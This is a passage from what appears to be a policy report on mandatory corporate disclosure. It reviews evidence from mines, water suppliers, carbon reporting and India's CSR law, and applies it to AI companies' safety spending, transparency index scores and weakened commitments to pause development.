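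Berg and colleagues also found signs of a halo effect. An agency that gave a company a high score on one subject was more likely to give it high scores on others. After accounting for the company and subject being scored, the agency's general view of the company explained 15% of the variation in scores. A reviewer who admires an AI company could similarly be lenient when it leaves out its staff numbers. As a precaution, different people could score each subject without seeing the other scores.

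Forcing every organisation to use the same rating method in response would be a mistake. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) argue that a standard ESG rating would make an imperfect measure permanent, give companies a fixed target to manipulate, and remove the incentive to find a better measure. They also think existing ratings contain some useful information even though they disagree. The 2022 study suggests standardising what companies disclose instead. For AI safety, every rating organisation would start with the same staff, compute and spending figures, and publish how it turned them into a grade. Readers could then see whether two organisations disagreed about the facts or about what is important.

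### A checklist for readers

A bad answer to one of these questions is a reason to ask the company for an explanation, and several bad answers are a reason to disregard the figure.

1. **Could a record prove the claim wrong?** If not, treat the figure as missing.
2. **What is the percentage a share of?** Look for the total, the period and the definition of safety work.
3. **What changed since last year?** Check the definitions, the reporting limits, the monitoring and the models covered. Ask for last year's figure under the new rules.
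4. **If safety spending rose, what fell?** A similar fall in product testing or another nearby category may mean that the company has relabelled old work.
5. **Who chose the cases?** For any success rate, find out how many models, tests or problems the company left out, and whether they were the hardest.
6. **Which lines are blank?** Judge the gaps by how much money or danger they cover, not by how many there are.
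7. **Does anyone else have a record?** Cloud suppliers, grant recipients and companies affected by an incident may be able to confirm the figure.
8. **Who checked the report, and what could they not see?** An auditor's approval of the total staff count says nothing about how the company classified its projects.

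## What reporting rules changed in other industries

Even an accurate report is useful only if someone acts differently because of it. Economists use the term "real effects" for the changes a reporting rule causes in what a company does, as opposed to what it says. No government has yet made AI companies file comparable figures on their safety spending, so the best evidence on real effects comes from mines, factories, water suppliers and restaurants. Most of this evidence is encouraging, but the closest match to a safety-spending target, an Indian law on corporate giving, seems to have led some of the most generous companies to give less.

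### Separating a rule's effect from everything else

Suppose a country makes mines publish their injury figures, and injuries then fall by 10%. They might have fallen anyway because of better equipment, so researchers find similar mines that the rule doesn't cover and subtract the change at those mines from the change at the covered ones. This is called difference-in-differences.

American drinking water provides a real example. Since a 1996 change in the law, water suppliers have had to tell their customers every year about any violations of water standards, starting with violations in 1998. Suppliers serving 500 people or fewer only had to provide a report on request, while larger ones had to publish it, for example in a local newspaper. Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2022), in *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?*, matched each larger supplier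 with a small one that had the same type of ownership and water source, was in the same region, and had a similar record of violations that endanger health. Before any further adjustment, the yearly number of these violations per 1,000 suppliers changed like this:

| | Before 1998 | From 1998 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers that had to publish a report | 127 | 104 | −23 |
| Suppliers that only had to provide one on request | 117 | 133 | +16 |
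| Difference between the two changes | | | −39 |

Violations fell by 23 among the larger suppliers (the first row) but rose by 16 among the small ones. If the larger suppliers would otherwise have had the same rise, their violations would have reached 143, so the rule prevented 39 violations (31% of the original 127) rather than 23. After adjusting for suppliers' size and for events in each state, the researchers estimated an overall reduction of about 33%.

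The calculation only works if the two groups would have changed in the same way without the rule. Researchers can't observe this directly, but they can check whether the groups changed in similar ways in earlier years and look for other events that affected only one of them. They also have to consider whether the rule affected the comparison group. For example, some small water suppliers may have published reports voluntarily, which would make the true effect larger than the estimate.

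### Drinking water

The national study followed up *The impacts of the "right to know"* (Bennear and Olmstead, 2008), which covered 517 suppliers in Massachusetts between 1990 and 2003. Bennear and Olmstead estimated that requiring the largest suppliers to mail the report to every customer cut their violations by 30–44%. Baker and colleagues studied 46,900 suppliers and found that having to disclose mattered more than how suppliers did it, and that the improvement lasted at least four years.

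It's not obvious why the rule worked. Customers can't switch to another water supplier. If their complaints had caused the improvement, it might have been greater in richer areas or in areas that voted Democratic, but it wasn't. Baker and colleagues think the suppliers probably learned to run their systems better, though they had no data on what the suppliers changed. The suppliers already knew about their violations, because they had been reporting them to the government for years.

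The suppliers could also have looked better without making the water safer. More disinfectant kills more microbes but creates by-products that may cause cancer. Baker and colleagues found no sign that suppliers had reduced one danger by increasing the other. Earlier research had detected suppliers timing their tests to avoid finding violations, and Baker and colleagues couldn't rule this out because checking would have meant collecting paper records for every supplier. Their main results also don't include the cost of the improvements.

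### Mine-safety records

In April 2010, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded by adding a rule to that year's Dodd-Frank Act, which was mainly about banks. The rule required companies registered with the SEC to include their mines' serious safety violations in quarterly and annual financial reports, and to announce any order about an imminent danger within four business days.

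The government had published the same records on a website since 2000, but few people visited it, and it was hard to work out which company owned which mine. *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) could therefore test whether moving public information to a more prominent place has an effect. It compared 2,726 mines whose owners had to follow the rule with 23,533 whose owners did not.

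Violations found per hour of inspection fell by 11% at the covered mines relative to the others, and injuries fell by 13%. But coal mines produced 7.1% less per hour worked, a loss the researchers estimated at about 0.9% of revenue.

Minor violations fell along with serious ones. They should have risen if inspectors had become more lenient and were recording serious violations as minor ones. Inspectors had a possible reason to do this, since they knew a serious violation would appear in a financial report. The study also counted only injuries that caused death, permanent disability or at least a week off work, and these are hard to hide.

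Another worry is that the explosion itself frightened SEC-registered companies more than it did private owners. But after a 2006 disaster led to a different safety law that applied to every mine, the two groups responded in much the same way.

Investors were probably part of the reason for the improvement. Share prices fell by an average of 0.4% when companies announced an imminent-danger order, and by 2% the first time a company did so. Before the rule, when the orders appeared only on the government website, share prices had hardly moved in response. The share-price estimates are imprecise, but mutual funds also reduced their holdings after the announcements, especially funds that promise socially responsible investing.

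This suggests that a safety figure in an AI company's annual report, which senior managers have to certify, could have more effect than the same figure in a blog post. But a dangerous mine can cost investors money through fines and closures, whereas they might welcome a low share of safety work at an AI company.

### Carbon emissions

Two reporting rules for greenhouse gases had similar effects in different ways. From 2013, UK-incorporated companies listed on a major stock exchange had to put their total emissions in their annual reports. As with the mines, much of the information was already public, because the European emissions trading system published independently verified figures for individual factories. Under the new rule, readers no longer had to find all of a company's factories and add up their emissions.

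*The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) used the factory figures to compare 24 British companies with 104 listed elsewhere in the EU between 2009 and 2018. The British companies' emissions fell by about 8% relative to the others. Their gross margins (sales minus production costs, as a share of sales) did not change significantly.

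*Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure* (Jouvenot and Krueger, 2019) studied the same rule and estimated a fall of about 16%. It found that companies had achieved this through costly changes to their operations. The 8% estimate is probably more reliable because it uses verified emissions, while the 16% estimate uses voluntary reports and outside estimates. Still, 24 companies is a small group. The verified figures also cover only what a company's own factories emit, so a company could lower them by shutting down its own generator and buying electricity from a power station.

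Companies can also move emissions to suppliers. *Measuring Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (Mahieux, Sapra and Zhang, 2025) includes this possibility in a theoretical model where disclosure rules also differ between jurisdictions. An AI company could similarly raise its reported safety share by moving capability research to a partner whose spending it doesn't have to disclose.

An American rule made thousands of factories and other industrial sites measure their greenhouse gas emissions from 2010, but the government did not publish the figures until January 2012. *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking* (Tomar, 2023) used this delay to study measurement and publication separately, comparing American sites with Canadian ones that had been reporting since 2004. American emissions fell by 7.9% relative to Canadian ones after publication, but there was no significant fall while sites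 were only measuring and reporting to the government. The second result is less certain because Tomar had to estimate the American sites' emissions before 2010.

Companies seem to have used the figures to compare their own sites with their rivals'. Sites that looked worse than similar ones in the published data tended to make larger cuts afterwards, and differences between sites in the same industry shrank by 20–31%. The companies also temporarily increased their investment by an amount equal to 2.5% of their assets. Their gross margins did not change significantly.

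There was little sign of pressure from customers, investors or the public. However, the cuts were larger in states whose senators favoured action on climate change, so companies may have been trying to prevent stricter laws. The government could fine a company up to $37,500 a day for breaking the reporting rule, but it had never taken action against anyone by the time of Tomar's paper.

This is a good argument for publishing at least some AI safety figures instead of sending them all to a regulator. But comparison with rivals could work differently for AI companies. A factory manager who learns that a rival burns less fuel can save money by copying it. The same motive could lead an AI company to cut its safety spending if it learns that a rival spends less.

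### Social-responsibility reports in China

In 2008, China made some listed companies publish reports on their social responsibility, such as their treatment of workers and the environment. The rule did not require them to spend anything. *The effect of mandatory CSR disclosure on firm profitability and social externalities* (Chen, Hung and Wang, 2018) used difference-in-differences and found that profitability fell at the companies that had to report. Industrial water pollution and sulphur dioxide emissions also fell in the cities most affected by the rule.

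This was a better result for the public than for shareholders. It's weaker evidence about reporting than the carbon studies, because the pollution figures are for whole cities and include factories whose owners didn't have to report. Chinese companies may also have taken the rule as a sign that officials wanted them to do more, and responded to the officials more than to anyone who read the reports, so a government elsewhere that copied the rule might not get the same response.

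### Restaurant hygiene grades

The most famous success story about disclosure rules, that of restaurant hygiene grades in Los Angeles County, may not be true. In 1998, the county made restaurants display their grades in their windows. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effects of Information on Product Quality*, found that inspection scores rose, customers began to favour cleaner restaurants, and hospital cases of food poisoning fell by an estimated 20%. The result influenced many later disclosure rules.

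In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) re-analysed the hospital data and concluded that the 20% fall "does not hold up". The original study covered 1995 to 1999, while the new data ran from 1983 to 2009, according to *The False Promise of Simple Information Disclosure*, an earlier version of the re-analysis. The researchers showed that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state before Los Angeles introduced grades.

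An outbreak like that can easily create a false effect. Suppose Los Angeles normally has 100 hospital cases a month, an outbreak raises this to 125, and the county introduces grades just as the outbreak fades. Cases then fall by 20%, back to 100, even if the grades do nothing. Northern California had no such outbreak, so its cases stay level, and the whole fall in Los Angeles appears as an effect of the grades in a difference-in-differences comparison.

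In their 2019 reply, Jin and Leslie stood by their conclusion that cases had fallen in Los Angeles relative to the rest of California. But they acknowledged that the fall was not statistically significant when Los Angeles was compared with the rest of Southern California, which is the more convincing comparison because those counties had the outbreak too. The grades might also have improved restaurants in neighbouring counties, for example through chains that operate in several counties. That would hide a real effect, but the simpler explanation is that cases fell because the outbreak ended.

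The dispute is about illness, so the grades may still have changed where people ate. But the higher inspection scores are not strong evidence of cleaner kitchens, because Jin and Leslie themselves found that inspectors became more likely to give scores just above the boundary for a better grade once they knew customers would see the grade.

### India's 2% rule

Unlike these rules, India's Companies Act of 2013 set a minimum level of spending. From April 2014, companies above certain size or profit thresholds had to spend at least 2% of their net profit on social causes or explain why they hadn't. *Incentives for corporate social responsibility in India* (Bansal, Khanna and Sydlowski, 2021) describes the Act as the first law of its kind in the world. Companies could largely choose which projects to support, just as an AI company would probably choose its own safety research if it had to devote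 a minimum share of its resources to safety.

Dharmapala and Khanna (2016), in *The Impact of Mandated Corporate Social Responsibility*, found that the law raised spending among companies that had been spending less than 2%. But in a group of large companies whose records they collected by hand, those that had been spending more than 2% cut back.

Companies that gave generously to improve their reputations may have cut back because they got less credit once all their competitors had to give too. Managers may also have come to see 2% as the right amount and anything above it as waste. Some of the fall may have had nothing to do with the law, because a company that spends unusually heavily in one year often spends less in the next.

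A minimum safety share for AI companies could go wrong in the same way. Suppose a law sets the minimum at 6% of research spending, and two companies respond like this:

| | Research budget | Safety spending before | Safety spending after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | $2 billion | $60 million (3%) | $120 million (6%) |
| Company B | $6 billion | $600 million (10%) | $480 million (8%) |
| Both | $8 billion | $660 million | $600 million |

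Both companies comply and the worst performer has doubled its spending, but total safety spending has fallen by $60 million. A regulator that looked only at how many companies met the minimum would call the law a success. To discourage such cuts, the law could require any company that reduces its safety share to explain why, even if it remains above the minimum. Publishing an industry total, where confidentiality allows, would also reveal the fall.

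Manchiraju and Rajgopal (2017), in *Does Corporate Social Responsibility (CSR) Create Shareholder Value?*, compared companies on either side of the thresholds in India's law and estimated that the law reduced the share prices of those it covered by an average of 4.1%. This is surprisingly large, because a company that gave away 2% of its profit for ever and got nothing in return should lose only about 2% of its value. Investors may have expected further costs or stricter rules later, or the estimate may be too high. *Who Benefits from Mandatory CSR?* also found that the law reduced companies' value on average, though some consumer-goods companies that had already been giving voluntarily benefited.

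### Five features that help reporting work

Hombach and Sellhorn argue in a 2019 research survey, which Downar and colleagues summarise, that a reporting rule needs precise standards and enforcement to change what companies do. The rule should also make important information public or easier to find, and managers must be able and willing to improve the figure they report.

The cases here can be compared on five specific features that help reporting rules change what companies do: a measurable harm, a unit that means the same thing for every company, someone who will act on the figures, a fairly cheap way to improve, and an authority that can check companies and punish them.

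| Rule | Measurable harm | Comparable unit | Identifiable user | Cheap response | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine-safety records | Injuries | Violations per inspection hour | Investors | About 0.9% of revenue | Government inspectors |
| UK carbon reports | Emissions | Tonnes | Unclear | Margins about the same | Verified factory data; fines for directors |
| US site emissions | Emissions | Tonnes | Rival companies | Extra investment; margins about the same | Fines available but unused |
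| Drinking-water reports | Unsafe water | Violations of legal limits | Perhaps the suppliers | Unknown | Government regulators |
| Chinese social reports | Local pollution | No single unit | Perhaps officials | Profitability fell | Unclear |
| Restaurant grades | Food poisoning | Grades | Diners | Probably | Health inspectors |
| India's 2% rule | None | Share of profit | Unclear | Share prices fell 4.1% | Companies could explain instead |
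| AI safety spending | Hard to measure | Possible with a standard | Staff, regulators and rivals | For small increases | Little so far |

Every reporting rule with good evidence of success targets a harm that can be measured. This is partly because researchers can't show that a rule reduced a harm nobody counts, so the pattern doesn't prove that a rule needs a measurable harm to work. AI safety spending is a weak measure of harm because more spending does not necessarily mean fewer dangerous incidents.

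A standard could define a comparable unit for AI safety spending, but measuring that spending will never be as simple as weighing carbon dioxide, because someone has to decide what counts as safety.

Reporting rules seem able to improve an industry's performance even without an identifiable outside user of the information. Water suppliers improved although their customers couldn't leave, and American factories cut emissions with little visible pressure from the public. People inside both industries may have used the information to do their jobs better. A safety researcher at an AI company could similarly use published figures to argue for more compute if rival companies gave their researchers more.

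How much the response costs depends on how much change the public wants. For the fictional company with the one-page form, raising the safety-only share of research spending from 5% to 6% would take only 0.6% of its total spending. Raising it to one-third, as Bengio and colleagues proposed, would take another $1.7 billion, or 17% of total spending. Relabelling existing projects would cost almost nothing in either case, so companies would be more tempted to relabel when outsiders demand a larger increase.

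Enforcement may be the largest difference between these industries and AI. A mine or water supplier that reported a violation had already broken a safety rule, so the report added publicity to an existing legal duty. American factories had no general limit on their greenhouse gas emissions, but some owners probably feared that Congress would set one. AI companies don't have to devote a minimum share of their resources to safety, and they have little to fear from reporting a low share unless legislators seem ready to set a minimum.

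Even the successful rules produced modest changes. If reporting raised the fictional company's 5% safety share by the same proportion as it cut British carbon emissions, the share would rise to 5.4%. An effect as large as the one on drinking water would raise it to about 6.7%. Both are far below a one-third share, though the comparisons are rough because spending more on safety is different from polluting less.

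## Whether reporting has changed AI companies' conduct

No rule yet requires AI companies to report their safety spending, so nobody can measure the effect of one. But outsiders have been scoring the companies on their published evidence since 2023, and the scores give some idea of how companies respond to this scrutiny. They might disclose more, adopt the practices being scored, or put more money, compute and staff into safety. A company could rise in a ranking by publishing its whistleblowing policy without hiring any more safety researchers. The evidence that scrutiny has an effect is strongest for disclosure and weakest for resources.

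### Whether companies disclose more

The Foundation Model Transparency Index has the longest record. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports average scores of 37 out of 100 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. Companies seem to have become more transparent and then less so, but the test also changed.

In 2023 the researchers searched for public information themselves. In 2024 they kept the same 100 indicators but asked 19 companies to write reports, and 14 agreed. On average, each of the 14 made new information public on 16.6 indicators. Some of it was minor, such as several companies' statements that they did not use human labour to create training data. This is still the clearest case of scrutiny leading companies to disclose more, because they published the new information in reports they wrote for the index.

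In 2025 the researchers rewrote most of the test. Only nine indicators stayed the same, and 55 were completely new. Some became harder. A company could once earn a point for a description of its model's abilities as broad as "text generation", but now had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for. Others became easier, since a company that lacked some information could earn the point by naming the supplier that had it. The companies covered also changed, so it's fairer to follow the six that appear in all three editions:

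| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Average | 36 | 54 | 43 |

Elsewhere in the same paper, the 2025 scores for Anthropic and Meta are three points lower, but the pattern is the same. The six companies' average fell by 11 points in 2025, while the average for the whole index fell by 17, so the change in which companies were included explains only part of the fall. Harder questions could explain some of the rest.

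Some companies stopped giving information they had given before. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider in 2024 but did not name one in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped publishing the size of its training data and the compute it used. Participation also fell. Only seven of the 23 companies contacted in 2025 agreed to write a report.

IBM's score, by contrast, rose from 64 to 95 on the new test. Nearly all of its answers follow the format of the sample answers the researchers had sent out, which is good evidence that the index shaped what IBM published. This evidence doesn't show why IBM made the effort, but IBM sells AI to other businesses and advertises its models as trustworthy, so it may have wanted a high score to show customers.

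Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took five consecutive places in the middle of the 2025 ranking. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies this large want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. Anthropic and OpenAI scored zero on all nine compute indicators, including the one on how a company divides compute among its teams. IBM, Writer and DeepSeek all disclosed how they divide theirs.

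### Whether companies adopt the practices that are scored

The Future of Life Institute grades companies' practices as well as their openness. For its July 2026 index, seven reviewers assessed 37 indicators in six areas, such as safety frameworks and governance. Each reviewer graded only the areas they knew about and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades in each area and then averaged the six areas, on a scale where a C is 2.0 and an F is 0. These are the results from its last two editions:

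| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) | −0.01 |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) | −0.03 |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) | −0.07 |
| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) | +0.22 |
| Z.ai | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) | −0.24 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) | −0.11 |
| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) | −0.52 |
| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) | −0.55 |

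OpenAI's lower grade means very little. If four reviewers graded each area, only two or three of them marking OpenAI one step lower in a single area would produce a fall of 0.03. Two of the eight earlier reviewers had also left, a new one had joined, and the institute had added indicators on safety incidents and military use.

The falls at xAI and DeepSeek are too large to dismiss in this way, but xAI's may have been partly because it did not return the 2026 survey. Its grades fell most in governance and information sharing, where reviewers rely heavily on what companies tell them. Answering the survey is also one of the indicators for information sharing. Meta returned the survey after missing the previous one, and its grade rose most in information sharing. Both companies' scores could have moved even if neither changed how it builds AI. DeepSeek answered neither survey, so its fall needs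 a different explanation.

Steady scores can also hide changes. Anthropic's total barely moved, but its grades rose in four areas and fell in two. Reviewers are supposed to apply absolute standards, but they may expect more of a company as its models become more dangerous. A company could then improve its practices and keep the same grade.

The longer-term trend is more encouraging. In the first index, in December 2024, Anthropic got a C, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a D+, xAI a D- and Meta an F, according to the United Nations University's *AI Safety Alert*. By July 2026, all except xAI had a better grade. But the institute can't verify what companies report, so a better grade may only mean that a company describes its safety work better.

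Whistleblowing policies are probably the best example of a company adopting a practice that the index scores. In mid-2025, the Future of Life Institute noted that only OpenAI had published its policy. Anthropic then gave the institute more details and promised to publish its own policy, which it did by the next summer. The institute deserves some credit, since nearly half of its survey questions are about whistleblowing, but California's law protecting some AI employees who report dangers also took effect during this period. A published policy also doesn't guarantee that whistleblowers are treated well. The institute's reviewers judged that the track records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba didn't match their policies.

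### Weaker promises to pause

The clearest change in the companies' published commitments was for the worse. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, set levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level required. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes a passage saying that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the models advance faster than the safeguards.

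Anthropic dropped that commitment in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying that it didn't make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost reported that Anthropic also blamed a lack of effective regulation. The new policy has an appendix on commitments that depend on competitors. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers describe what remains as a promise to consider pausing under certain conditions.

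People disagree about how firm Anthropic's old promise was. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one participant wrote that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy was binding on the company. The discussion also includes a concession that it was easy to get this impression and that Anthropic was responsible for it.

Meta changed its wording less noticeably. In its earlier framework, Meta promised to "stop development" if a model reached the critical risk threshold and Meta could not reduce the risk. In the 2026 version, Meta wrote that it would instead "implement the measures outlined in Table 1". How much Meta has given up depends on how strict those measures are, but the sentence no longer contains a promise to stop. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) described the new framework as "significantly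 updated and more rigorous".

On the other two companies, one of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers judged that OpenAI's updated framework lets it adjust its requirements in response to competitors' actions, and that Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework. Semafor reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators. Anthropic and OpenAI have since said they support having the option of a pause, but only if rivals in several countries, including China, stop at the same time under terms everyone can verify.

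The companies weakened their promises even after publishing them, but publication made the changes visible because anyone could compare two dated documents. Outsiders could never do this with OpenAI's 20% compute pledge. Publication also put pressure on Anthropic to explain itself. But a company that sees how much criticism Anthropic received may write vaguer commitments from the start. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some outsiders now consider AI companies' safety commitments worthless.

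A summary grade can miss this kind of change. Meta's grade for safety frameworks rose from D+ to C-, even though a reviewer criticised its retreat on pausing in the same edition. The reviewers gave Meta credit for covering risks in more detail in its new framework. A reader who followed only the grades would have thought Meta's commitments had become stronger.

A company's weaker promise is not enough to predict what it will do. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August 2026, a month after the institute criticised its framework.

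### Whether companies put more into safety

The indexes contain almost nothing on whether companies put more into safety, and the best-known study of AI companies' promises, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), has only a little. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including one to advance AI safety research. The study split these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company got a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described.

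The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%. The scores partly measure openness, because a company that kept its promise but published no evidence got no credit. They can also be too generous. Anthropic received full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images because it didn't generate any.

Twelve of the 16 companies got the point for advancing safety research, but it was easy to earn. Amazon got it for developing and sharing tools for safeguards and safety tests, and a company with a hundred researchers would have got the same single point. Only Google and Inflection passed the study's tougher test of whether companies empowered their trust and safety teams, which deal with abuse and other harms. To pass, a company had to name such a team and show that the team had adequate resources or real authority.

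Neither result shows that the commitments changed anything, because the researchers didn't score the companies before they signed. Some may already have been doing the same research. The first seven companies to sign scored 69% on average and the next eight scored 45%, although both groups had more than 15 months to act. Wang and colleagues think the first group's business practices probably fitted the commitments better to begin with.

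Nobody outside the companies knows whether scrutiny has led them to put more resources into safety, because the available data (staff counts, publication lists and a one-week compute figure from Anthropic) are too patchy to show a trend.

### Other explanations

The best case that scrutiny has worked is the spread of safety frameworks. By mid-2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published and updated one, and the Future of Life Institute found that they had become fuller as legal deadlines approached. Several things were happening at once, however:

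| Possible cause | Evidence for it | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Public scrutiny | Companies wrote reports for the Transparency Index, and IBM copied its format | Why OpenAI and others later withheld information |
| Law | Companies revised their frameworks as deadlines approached | Why Anthropic published its first framework in 2023 |
| Competition | Anthropic cited it when it dropped its promise to pause | Why companies publish frameworks at all |
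| New capabilities | Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of unknown software flaws | Why promises to pause became weaker |
| Staff pressure | Employees invite critics to speak and debate whether to stop | Why changes came when they did |

Legal requirements closely match which companies have published frameworks. All five that have published one are American, and California has required large developers to do so since January 2026. The three Chinese companies in the index and Mistral, which is French, have not published one. Mistral signed the EU code, but the code doesn't require it to publish a full framework.

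Legal rules also seem to have affected what companies put in their frameworks. Google added harmful manipulation, a risk that the EU code also names, to its framework. Wan and colleagues treat this as evidence of the code's influence. One of them helped to write the code and leads the index, so he has an interest in both having an effect. Max Tegmark has a similar interest in the Future of Life Institute's index. He told Axios that the rise in the number of companies answering its survey "shows that they care", but the number was five in both of the last two editions.

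Competition mostly pushes companies away from safety work. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites a forecast that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years, and they will need better products than their rivals to earn that back. This pressure makes it harder to tell from results whether scrutiny works. If safety's share of spending fell from 5% to 4%, outsiders would conclude that scrutiny had failed, even if the share would have fallen to 3% without it.

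Staff pressure is the hardest cause to separate from disclosure, because employees read the published figures too. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns, told Mills that AI companies' staff keep discussing whether they should stop. A bad grade could give them an argument to use with their managers. Tegmark says his survey already affects internal discussions, but he hasn't said which decisions it changed.

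### A test that could separate the causes

None of these studies isolates the effect of disclosure, because none compares the companies with similar ones that nobody scored.

The American state laws offer little basis for such a comparison. California's started a year before those of New York and Illinois, but the main developers do business in all three states, so California's law already covers them and leaves few developers to compare them with. The revenue threshold of $500 million is more promising, because researchers could compare developers just above it with developers just below. But few companies are that close to the threshold, and a result for them might not apply to OpenAI, which is far larger. The existing laws also don't require any figures on safety spending.

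A better test would be part of a new reporting law:

1. For two years, every large developer sends audited safety figures to a regulator, which keeps them confidential.
2. In the third year, the regulator publishes the figures for half the companies, chosen at random. It publishes the rest two years later.
3. Researchers compare how safety's share of research spending changes in the two groups, using difference-in-differences.

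The confidential years would provide the "before" figures that the White House study lacked. Choosing the first group at random would stop the most safety-minded companies from all ending up in it. Competition, new capabilities and other laws would affect both groups, so they would be less likely to distort the result. Researchers should also check mixed work and staff numbers, in case companies respond by relabelling other work as safety work.

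The result would not include any effect of having to measure and report to the regulator, because both groups have to do that.

The main weakness is the small number of companies. With six, there are only 20 ways to choose the three that publish first. Even the clearest result, in which all three then increase their safety share by more than any of the others, would occur by chance one time in 20. With four companies, two in each group, it would occur by chance one time in six.

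Studying more companies would help, but only if the effect was large. Assume that a company's safety share typically moves up or down by about one percentage point for unrelated reasons. If publication raised a 5% share to 6.7%, in line with the drinking-water result, researchers would need about seven companies in each group to have a good chance of detecting the increase. If publication raised the share to only 5.4%, in line with the British carbon result, they would need about 100 in each group, far more than the number of frontier developers.

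Companies would also read their rivals' published figures. If OpenAI published a high share and Google DeepMind, whose figures were still confidential, raised its own in response, the difference between the groups would shrink and publication would appear to have had less effect than it did. Companies in the second group might also increase their spending early because they would know that their own figures would be published later.

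Researchers should therefore look at how decisions were made as well as at the totals. The regulator could let them read the safety teams' budget requests under a confidentiality agreement. They could then check whether a team had cited a rival's published figure when it asked for more compute, and whether it got the compute.
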